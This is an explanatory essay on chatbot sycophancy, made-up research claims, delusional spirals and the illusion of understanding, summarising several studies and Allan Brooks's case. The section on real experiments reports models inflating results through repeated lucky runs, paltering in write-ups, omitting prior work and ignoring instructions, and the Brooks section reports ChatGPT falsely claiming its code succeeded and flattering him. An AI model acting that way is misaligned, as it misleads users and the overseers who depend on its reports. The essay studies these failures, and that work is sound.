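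By now the obvious questions about the original idea are harder to see. Some families raise cruel children. A child also wants its parents' affection, and it isn't clear what would play that role in a language model.

### Where the steps come from

Developers first train a language model on a very large amount of text, a stage called pretraining. The model predicts the next word or piece of a word, and training adjusts it to assign a higher probability to the one that came next. To predict well, the model has to learn which words go together in each kind of writing. In alignment papers, for example, "value" often appears near "learning" or "drift", and a new framework usually gets an abbreviation. This process is well established, and it explains how a chatbot can rewrite a remark about families in the style of a research paper.

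Pretraining probably explains the order of the steps too. A typical machine-learning paper names a method, describes its components, states it mathematically and reports how much it improved on an older method. The conversation followed the same order. In such papers, a number usually follows words like "reduced value drift by", so a model can produce one even if nobody has measured anything. This is an inference from how pretraining works, and it can't be the whole explanation, because chatbots often admit that they haven't run a test.

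The next stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant. People, or AI models standing in for them, rate replies, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This plausibly favours replies that build on whatever the user has proposed, though that is harder to establish. Someone who asks for the mathematics of an idea will probably rate an equation above a question about what "bonding" means. The ratings can also encourage praise.

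Experiments on small models support part of this explanation. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds on Frankfurt's idea of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth. It uses multiple-choice questions to estimate the probability a model assigns to a statement, and records whether the model asserts that statement to a user. The paper's Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the probabilities and the assertions. The index is near 0 if the model's claims follow the probabilities. It is also near 0 if the model consistently claims the opposite, which fits Frankfurt's view that a liar has to keep track of the truth. An index near 1 means that the claims are almost uncorrelated with the probabilities.

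Liang and colleagues tested two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, as shopping assistants before and after post-training aimed at users' immediate satisfaction. When Llama-3-8b had no information on whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the feature was there in 20.9 percent of cases before this training and 84.5 percent afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the figure rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent. The index rose by 0.285, mostly because the models' replies stopped reflecting their estimates, not because the estimates got worse. The share of replies with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80 percent.

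Companies don't train chatbots only for immediate satisfaction. The effects were also much smaller outside the shopping task, where unverified claims and empty rhetoric each rose by about 9 percent across 2,400 requests to 100 kinds of assistant. An AI model did the labelling. People who labelled the same kind of material agreed with each other only slightly more than they would have by chance, though the AI matched them whenever at least 80 percent of them agreed. The team also tested larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but didn't compare them before and after post-training. The study is good evidence that training for approval can produce confident, unsupported claims, but weak evidence about how often commercial chatbots make them in 2026.

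It also found that empty rhetoric had no measurable effect on shoppers' decisions, but unverified claims made those decisions worse. By analogy, the unverified 37 percent figure may harm the parent more than the empty rhetoric about three layers.

Developers try to stop chatbots from making up research. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test of how chatbots respond to five classes of request, from naive curiosity to deliberate fraud. Matt Spick, a biomedical scientist who has studied the surge in low-quality papers linked to LLMs, concluded that guard rails are easy to get around, especially when developers make models agreeable to keep users engaged.

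The last step in the conversation has a simpler cause. A chatbot writes each reply using the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Once the 37 percent is in the transcript, nothing there distinguishes it from a measured result. This mechanism is established, and it plausibly explains why coined terms come to seem settled, since in most documents a writer defines a term once and then uses it freely. The parent could check by opening a new conversation, with memory and web search off, and asking for the layers of Familial Value Transmission. The chatbot should have to ask what the term means or make up its own layers, which would probably be different.

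### The same features in real posts

LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, makes the posts it rejects public. The five discussed here all carry notices about reliance on LLMs. A notice doesn't prove that the writer relied on one, and one author says they wrote the whole post themselves. Two of the posts come from the same project, and five examples are too few to show how common any feature is. The authors are trying to help with a serious problem, and most of them ask for criticism.

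*WFGY* presents a framework for correcting an LLM's reasoning as it runs. Its four modules are called BBMC, BBPF, BBCR and BBAM. The first measures "deviation from intended meaning" using KL divergence, a real and useful measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. But calculating it requires a probability distribution for the intended meaning, and the post doesn't explain where that would come from. A reader who recognises KL divergence may assume that this part of the work is complete.

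The post also reports a 23.2 percent increase in "semantic precision" and a 42.1 percent gain in reasoning success on ten standard test sets. It doesn't define semantic precision, and the test sets it names measure whether a model's answers are right. It also doesn't say which model was tested. The linked code and test scripts may answer these questions, but readers can't assess the figures from the post alone.

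*A Plain-Text Reasoning Kernel for Alignment Research*, from the same project, promises reasoning in which explicit formulas control every step, but it contains no formula. It also lists a "Knowledge Boundary Shield" that detects hallucinations in real time. Detecting hallucinations is a research problem in itself, and the name doesn't explain how the component would do it.

Other posts give an established word a new meaning. In *Recursive Alignment Theory (R.A.T.)*, a system counts as aligned if it keeps pursuing its current aims as it changes. By that definition, an AI that keeps trying to deceive its users is aligned, while one that gives up deception may not be. The author grants that the theory can't ensure human values and presents it as a necessary condition for any lasting alignment. Whether a system would keep its goals while modifying itself is a real question, but calling this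 stability "alignment" makes the theory seem to cover much more, including wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal. The post classifies wireheading as a failure of "recursive causality" without explaining how to prevent it.

Sometimes there is a good question under the expert-sounding text. *AI alignment impossible on current paradigms* is by a retiree who was writing books when they accidentally discovered what they call a "formal ontology". They then noticed that they could follow how alignment proposals were supposed to work, but couldn't always tell what the proposals assumed an AI should be aligned to. That question is worth asking, and it doesn't require a formal ontology. *Can axiomatic prompts act as global regularizers in LLMs?* aims to move from "conceptual hypotheses" to a "more rigorous, formal framework". It asks readers to stress-test its assumptions,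 which they can only do if the assumptions are specific enough to be wrong.

Authors often explain how they divided the work with a chatbot. In a note to *Amplified Alignment*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the author says the ideas were their own and that Opus, one of Anthropic's Claude models, helped put them into "proper terminology and academic structure". This disclosure is honest and useful, but formalising an idea usually means deciding exactly what it claims. If the model supplies the terminology, the author may never make those decisions. The parent, for example, never decided whether to add bonding and moral resonance or multiply them.

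None of these features shows that an idea is wrong, because good machine-learning papers also have abbreviations, named components, equations and exact percentages. Models learned to produce these features from such papers.

### Whether models can use the terms they define

A chatbot can usually define an established term correctly. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it also uses the term correctly.

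"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake. The paper calls a set of questions a keystone if only a person who understands the concept could answer them all correctly. A model might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person would, and so pass the same test without understanding it. The paper calls this "potemkin understanding", after the legend of Potemkin's fake villages. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but failed to rhyme the lines when asked to use the scheme. When asked about the result, it recognised that the words did not rhyme.

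The main experiment covered seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether examples fitted, to produce an example under given constraints and to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. In a separate test, they asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept and later asked it whether its own answer was an example.

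| Model | Misjudged examples | Failed to produce one | Failed to edit one | Contradicted its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

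Guessing would give 50 percent in the first and last columns, so the paper doubles the figures there to make 1 mean no better than chance. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objected that the doubling is confusing and makes the numbers look worse. Its author also halved the production and editing figures, but these appear to be ordinary error rates, because the paper's caption mentions doubling only for the judging task.

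The post's stronger objection is that the researchers never gave people the same tasks. Students memorise definitions they can't apply, as Feynman's did with Brewster's angle, so a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding in people too. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answered this by also requiring models to judge several examples correctly before counting them as understanding a concept. Models that passed this harder test did only modestly better on further examples. The researchers also listed mistakes they thought no person who understood the concept would make, but that is weaker evidence than a comparison with human scores. The critic also found the psychology data odd, since it came from 40 posts in a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Even so, the critic accepted the results as some evidence that the models generalised badly, and guessed that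 people would make fewer errors.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026. But anyone can test a current model the same way, by asking it to define reward hacking and then predict what the boat will do in the six-minute race. It may well get both right. "Bonding coherence" can't be tested this way, because no one has established what would count as using the term correctly.

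### When the experiment is real

The 37 percent in the invented conversation didn't come from an experiment. But many chatbots can now write and run programs, and some can work for hours as agents, so a user who asks for evidence may get a real experiment.

Suppose the parent asks an agent to test Familial Value Transmission. The agent writes 500 dilemmas and gives them to two copies of a model, one of which first reads a page about bonding and moral resonance. A third copy awards points for "evidence of bonding coherence", and the copy that read the page scores 20 points more. The code ran and the arithmetic is correct, but a model that has just read about bonding coherence is more likely to mention it. Fairer marking wouldn't solve the problem, because the parent's claim was about how an AI system should learn, and the experiment only compared two sets of instructions without training either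 copy.

An experiment can also measure the right thing and still mislead. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) reported a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each could use 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips but had no internet access. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO before.

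On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. Epoch credited it with 15 percent after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method achieved no improvement. Both models reported inflated results because, when they failed to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs whose scores varied by chance.

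Running a useless method several times and reporting only the best score can make it look like an improvement, even though every run is real. Suppose the method's scores are normally distributed around the old method's average, with a standard deviation of one point. A single run is as likely to fall below that average as above it, but the best of ten runs will beat it by about 1.5 points on average.

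In the transcripts, both models recognised that the repeated runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the runs only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye thought this was probably reward hacking, but couldn't tell how far it reflected deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

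Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that those methods were unhelpful, already known or both. Owen and Bye wrote that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". Liang and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. After post-training, paltering harmed shoppers in their study more than any other kind of bullshit did.

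Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still didn't fully match its results. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but its write-up didn't mention SDPO or say that the method was based on earlier work. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up. The change it then presented as its main novelty contributed little to its score.

This was one task with a small number of models, and not every agent will behave the same way. Prime Intellect, an AI company, also gave models research tasks without internet access and found large differences in how they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results. None produced a fundamentally new method, but AI models have achieved important research results elsewhere. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how often to get their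 work reviewed, so a user can't assume that an agent followed the plan they agreed on. Newer models also need checking on ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

Running a program many times can reduce the problem of lucky runs. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, in which the organisers ran each solution 200 times. Most of the gains by two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, came from shortening a training schedule that was longer than necessary. The programs were faster, but repeated runs can't show whether the idea behind them is new. To judge that, someone has to read the code and know what others have already tried.

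Epoch's researchers could find the repeated runs because they had the transcripts, and they knew how much improvement was possible because they had SDPO for comparison. The parent would probably see only the agent's summary, and would have no earlier result to compare it with.

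## How a chatbot's agreement makes users too confident

By the end of the invented conversation, the parent's idea had three layers, an equation and a made-up result, and the chatbot had never objected. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise users whether or not they are right. It can leave someone too confident in an idea even when every message is friendly and clear.

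The size of the error varies widely. The parent may think the idea has a fair chance of being important when it has only a small one, and may drop it after hearing a good objection. A few people have become certain, over weeks, that they had made a world-changing discovery, and explained away every sign that they hadn't. Journalists and researchers have mostly studied these severe cases, so there is less evidence about people like the parent.

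### How ratings reward agreement

Post-training on human ratings usually relies on a reward model, a program trained on people's choices between pairs of replies to predict how much raters would like a new one. Developers then train the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when RLHF makes a chatbot agree more with false statements.

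In an idealised version, training multiplies the chance of each reply by e^(βr) and then rescales the chances so that they add up to one. Here r is the reply's score and β is how hard the developers push towards high scores. Suppose a user says something false, and the chatbot agrees 30 percent of the time and corrects the user the rest of the time. If agreeing replies score one point higher than corrections and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, which raises the rate of agreement to 54 percent. If β is 2, the rate rises to 76 percent. If corrections score higher instead, training makes the chatbot agree less.

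Shapira and colleagues then checked whether agreeing or factual replies score higher in practice. They used prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the chatbot's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several replies, agreement increased on those prompts and fell on the rest.

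Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that shared mistakes do the most damage when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons let users rate replies to their own prompts. OpenAI trained its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, partly on these ratings.

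OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first statement about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

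In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings had probably made the shift towards agreement larger. It described no experiment that separated the effects of the changes. It was clearer about why its checks had failed. None of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. Users' approval was a poor test for this problem because the training had partly aimed at it.

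However, ratings may not be the main cause of sycophancy in every model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of their training. Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) before they train it on ratings. On a test of flattery in personal advice, one of the models, Tülu 3, scored 47.5 percent before supervised fine-tuning, 74.5 percent after it and 73.7 percent after training on ratings. Across the three models and three tests, training on ratings raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

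Human raters may still be partly responsible. Larger models already trained on ratings wrote many of the example answers, so the small models may have picked up the raters' preferences from those answers. The small average effect is also compatible with the calculation by Shapira and colleagues, because increases on some prompts can cancel out decreases on others. Ratings can clearly reward agreement, but developers who want to prevent sycophancy probably have to check the example answers too.

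### What tests of recent models show

Newer models resist some requests for agreement. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) gave 106 models 20 everyday decisions with two reasonable options each, such as choosing a cat's name, and allowed only yes or no answers. In five of six model families, the oldest models agreed about as often, or more often, when the user wrote "Willow is the better choice, right?" instead of asking neutrally whether Willow was the better choice. The newest models in those families agreed less often.

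This apparent progress depended on the wording. When the user wrote "I've settled on Willow. Is it the better choice?", 105 of the 106 models agreed more often than with the neutral question, by 24 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less with the "right?" version and 48 points more with the "settled" version. A developer who tested only the "right?" wording could conclude that such a model was no longer sycophantic. Neither name for the cat is wrong, so agreement isn't a mistake in these decisions, but the user's preference shouldn't change which name is better.

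Repeating a view can also make a model more likely to agree with it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three models on questions they could reliably answer correctly. A user's wrong opinion changed more of the models' answers when stated over several rounds than when stated once.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no increase in sycophancy over time. The average model was about as sycophantic as the chatbot in their main experiment, which was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user was already inclined to do.

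### A mathematical model of a delusional spiral

A delusional spiral is a long chatbot conversation in which the user becomes steadily more certain of something false. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine whether this can happen even to a user who reasons perfectly from what they believe about the chatbot.

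The conversation is about a yes-or-no question, H, whose true answer is H = 1. In the researchers' example, H = 1 means vaccines are safe and H = 0 means they are dangerous. The user starts out giving each answer a 50 percent probability. Each round has four steps.

1. The user voices one of the two views, at random, in proportion to their belief. A user who is 70 percent sure of H = 0 voices it 70 percent of the time.
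2. The bot privately sees two new facts. Each has a 60 percent chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40 percent chance of pointing away from it.
3. The bot reports a fact. With probability π (a measure of sycophancy here, not the number 3.14), it reports whatever best supports the view the user has just voiced, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it reports one of the two true facts at random.
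4. The user updates their belief with Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief.

A fact pointing towards H = 0 is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if H = 0 is true as if it is false (60 percent versus 40 percent). A user who trusts the bot therefore multiplies the odds of H = 0 by 1.5 after each such fact and divides them by 1.5 after each fact pointing the other way. One message for the false view takes the user's confidence in it from 50 to 60 percent, four take it to 84 percent, and eight to 96 percent. After 12, the odds are about 130 to 1, and the user is more than 99 percent sure of the false view. Only the difference between the number of messages for and against the false view matters, so 30 for and 18 against have the same effect as 12 for and none against.

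The user's belief also affects what the bot says next. A user who has heard a few misleading facts voices the false view more often, and the bot then supplies more facts in its favour. The bot isn't designed to promote the false view (H = 0), so if the first few messages happen to favour the truth, the same process makes the user certain of the truth.

Chandra and colleagues counted a spiral as catastrophic if the user became at least 99 percent sure of the false view within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. At π = 1, when the bot always validates the user's opinion, half of the simulated users ended up in a catastrophic spiral. A bot that made up facts at random also misled users, but less often at every level above zero, so false information alone doesn't account for the result.

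#### A bot that only tells the truth

A bot that is prevented from making things up can still support a user's false view by choosing which true fact to report. If it has two facts, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing towards the truth, both will do so 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6). In the other 64 percent of cases, the bot can report a fact that supports the false view. An impartial bot that picks a fact at random would do so 40 percent of the time.

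Early in the conversation, the bot's flattery makes no difference on average. A user who is 50 percent sure voices each view equally often. The flattering bot supports the false view 64 percent of the time when the user voices it, and 16 percent of the time when the user voices the true view, since both facts must then point to the false one. The average is 40 percent, the same as for the impartial bot. But suppose that, by bad luck, the user hears three more messages for the false view than against it. They are now 77 percent sure of it and voice it more often, so the next message has a 53 percent chance of supporting it too. From then on, the user tends to become more confident in the false view.

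With these numbers, about 15 percent of trusting users would eventually become 99 percent sure of the false view if they kept talking to a truthful bot that always flattered them. With an impartial bot, fewer than 1 percent would.

#### Users who know about sycophancy

The researchers also simulated users who knew that the bot might be sycophantic but not how often. These users estimated π from the bot's replies while working out the answer to H. The table compares the results for each of the four combinations with those for an impartial bot.

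| What the bot can report | What the user assumes | Catastrophic spirals |
|---|---|---|
| True or invented facts | The bot is impartial | More common at every π from 0.1, reaching half of conversations at π = 1 |
| True facts only | The bot is impartial | Less common than with invented facts, but still increase with π from 0.1 |
| True or invented facts | The bot may be sycophantic | Much rarer, but more common than with an impartial bot for π from 0.1 to 0.5 |
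| True facts only | The bot may be sycophantic | Rarer than for trusting users, but increase with π and exceed the impartial rate from 0.2 |

A suspicious user easily notices a bot that nearly always agrees with them and stops learning from it, so spirals become less common at high values of π when the bot can invent facts. Selectively presenting true facts is harder to detect, and it did more damage to suspicious users than inventing facts did.

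The effect on suspicious users is small, though. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 50 percent and accurately understands how the bot works can wrongly become 99 percent sure at most about 1 percent of the time, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they thought possible. The much higher rates come from users who mistakenly assume that the bot is impartial. They reason perfectly from that false assumption, so "ideal" in the paper's title needs careful reading. Chandra and colleagues anticipated the objection that the effect is small by quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

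The model leaves out much of what happens in real conversations. Simulated users learn only from the bot, whereas real users can ask a friend or run an experiment. Each message also gives simulated users new facts, and they know exactly how much weight to give them. A real chatbot often praises the same point again in different words, which should hardly change anyone's mind the tenth time. But real people may want their idea to be right, which the simulated users don't. The researchers chose numbers that seemed plausible, and said other choices change how often spirals happen but not the general pattern. The model therefore shows that agreement can mislead a careful person, but it can't be used to estimate how many people are misled.

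### Allan Brooks's three weeks

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto, spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT. The New York Times obtained the whole conversation and that August published an account, which DT Next reprinted as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

The conversation began when Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms, after his eight-year-old son had shown him a video about memorising 300 of its digits. They went on to talk about number theory and physics. Brooks remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, thought this was the turning point. Until then, the replies had been fairly straightforward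 and accurate.

ChatGPT then called one of Brooks's vague ideas about mathematics and time "revolutionary". Brooks, who hadn't finished high school, was sceptical. Eight hours after his question about pi, he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had achieved great things, including Leonardo da Vinci. Futurism reported that Brooks and the chatbot named the theory "chronoarithmics", partly because the name had a "strong, clear identity".

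Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT wrote real programs to test whether the theory could break standard encryption. When the programs made little progress, it falsely claimed that they had succeeded. It then urged him to warn the authorities, and he wrote to security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency. Only one person replied, a mathematician at a US agency who asked for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others were silent because his findings were so serious.

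Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time. The experts' continued silence troubled him, and he eventually asked whether he had imagined the whole thing. ChatGPT answered that "the work is sound". He then described the discovery to Google's Gemini, the chatbot he used at work, and it put the chance that the story was true at close to zero. When he went back to ChatGPT, it said after a long exchange that the discovery wasn't real, and he told it that it had made him "so so so sad".

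Brooks sensibly doubted the idea, asked for proof and wrote to experts. But he put the same question to the same chatbot 50 times, so its answers gave him far less evidence than 50 independent opinions would have. When the experts didn't reply, the chatbot explained their silence in a way that fitted his theory being right, though people usually ignore strangers' unproven theories too. The student in Yudkowsky's heat conduction example made a similar mistake by using an explanation that would have fitted either result.

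Gemini probably helped Brooks because it received the whole story at once, without the weeks of agreement that had led up to it, rather than because it was a different brand. When reporters gave excerpts of his ChatGPT conversation to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked them to continue it, both encouraged him much as ChatGPT had. This doesn't establish whether a fresh model's verdict is reliable. The withdrawn GPT-4o update can't explain ChatGPT's encouragement, because the conversation about pi began on 6 May, about a week after OpenAI had restored the earlier version.

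Experts disagreed about whether Brooks had been ill. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and thought Brooks's cannabis use could have contributed. His own therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, a researcher who had analysed other reported cases said they showed clear delusional beliefs, but not the hallucinations or disordered thinking found in schizophrenia. The popular phrase "AI psychosis" therefore implies a wider range of symptoms than most of these cases are known to involve.

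### Nineteen people's chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest close study of such conversations. It analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families connected with chatbots. In 37.5 percent of the chatbots' messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation. One user was told that an idea was exactly the kind of thing that becomes intellectual property worth billions. Chatbots often rephrased what a user had said, extended it, and then told the user how unusual they were and how much the idea could matter. About half of the logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as one about faster-than-light travel.

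The researchers looked for people who had been harmed. They recruited through a survey, personal referrals and the Human Line Project, a support group for people hurt by their use of chatbots. Some participants had already appeared in the news. The team also left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. The study therefore can't be used to estimate how often chatbots lead to delusions, and without ordinary conversations for comparison, it can't show whether 37.5 percent is unusual. Chatbots may tell many people that their ideas are hugely important without causing any lasting harm.

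The researchers used a version of Google's Gemini to label 391,562 messages because doing it by hand would have taken too long. The model read each message along with the three before it and scored how well it fitted each of 28 descriptions, such as "grand significance". The researchers then labelled 560 messages themselves, and the model's labels matched the majority of human raters 77.9 percent of the time. The model scored 0.566 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The human raters scored 0.613 on a similar measure of agreement with each other, so they also found these judgements difficult. The model did much worse on some descriptions, with a kappa of only 0.08 for whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities. Small differences between the study's percentages therefore don't mean much, but labelling errors probably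 didn't create the whole pattern of praise.

Moore and colleagues also found that conversations tended to continue for longer after messages that attributed grand significance to the user. The praise may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in a theory may have talked for longer and said more that invited praise. Neither explanation can be ruled out from the logs. Most of the messages also probably came from models that are now old. The researchers attributed 81 percent of the chats to GPT-4o, although they couldn't identify the model nine participants had used.

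### Differences between models and interfaces

Newer models can be much better, as an audit from April 2026 shows. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Another AI model played a troubled user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. The conversations started from 14 prompts about conspiracy theories, signs of mania or psychosis, and pseudoscience. Two research assistants graded each reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

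The researchers tested each model on the ChatGPT website and through the API, which lets programs send messages directly to a model. Most automated tests use an API because it is quick and cheap. On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn and flattered the user more often than it disagreed.

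Tests through the API didn't accurately reflect what people experience on the website. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better, so testing only through the API would have exaggerated the difference between the models.

Results also went out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 with those from a test another project ran through the same API in August, using the same 14 prompts. Harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour in August, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. OpenAI had probably changed the model without changing its name.

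The audit also has limits. The two assistants' grades for individual behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41, and an AI model playing a user may not behave like a real person. Brooks's conversation also ran to more than 5,000 exchanges, compared with 20 in the audit. Both models are now out of date, so the audit is weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026. It still gives a reason to distrust anyone who says a particular chatbot is or isn't sycophantic without explaining when and how they tested it.

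### Overrating an idea without a delusion

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice don't end up like Brooks, and its agreement may not even push them further towards what they already favoured. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,500 people to make a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then some discussed the decision with a chatbot, and all made a final choice.

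The chatbot mostly gave people arguments for what they already wanted to do. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than people who hadn't talked to a chatbot, by a modest 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart. When the experimenters told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, it brought people together less but still didn't drive them apart.

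Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learn from the information in a chatbot's replies while discounting the flattery they expect, much as the suspicious users did in the simulations. Consistent with that explanation, people who used AI at least once a week moved further from their initial leaning than people who used it less. Participants who talked to the chatbot also became more confident that they had made the best decision. Some of that added confidence was justified, because they also became slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer.

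These results count against the view that sycophantic advice usually makes people more extreme, but they are less reassuring about someone with a new theory of alignment. The participants had brief conversations about problems an experimenter had set, and the chatbot often had useful facts to offer. Someone who brings a chatbot their own theory is usually attached to it, and the chatbot may have no established facts to contribute. In the worst cases, the conversation lasts for weeks.

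The likely harm for most such people is overconfidence in an idea. Moore and colleagues quote the standard psychiatric definition of delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". The parent's confidence in Familial Value Transmission needn't be that fixed. Suppose the parent initially thinks the idea has a 10 percent chance of interesting researchers. If they treat each encouraging reply as evidence as strong as a fact in the simulations, four replies raise their estimate to 36 percent. That may be enough for them to spend a month writing up the theory, or to send it to a forum expecting a warm reception.

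The parent in that conversation need not be ill or foolish. They have only assumed that the chatbot would have been less encouraging about a worse idea. If it would have encouraged any idea equally, its four replies contain no information about this one, and the parent's estimate should still be 10 percent.

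## Why reading a fluent answer feels like understanding

Flattery can explain why the parent overrates Familial Value Transmission (FVT), but the parent probably also overrates how well they understand it. People can make that second mistake without any flattery, as they do when they overestimate how well they understand zippers and flush toilets.

### Trying to explain a zipper

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in "The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science" (2002). They taught participants a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then asked them to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 things, including zippers and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants next wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of these things, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism,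 and read an expert's explanation. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. They had overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

One likely reason is that people get little practice at explaining how things work. They soon find out whether they can cook pasta, but hardly anyone has had to explain a zipper. People may also confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want to know what to press, not how short-range radio carries the signal. Similarly, a person who can use "reward hacking" in a sentence may assume they know how reward hacking works.

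The drop in ratings is usually modest. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, repeated the procedure in three studies with 607 people. Average ratings fell from 3.38 to 3.13 in the second study, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and from 4.22 to 3.82 in the third, just over a quarter of a standard deviation. In the first study, ratings fell for devices but not reliably for procedures such as tying a tie.

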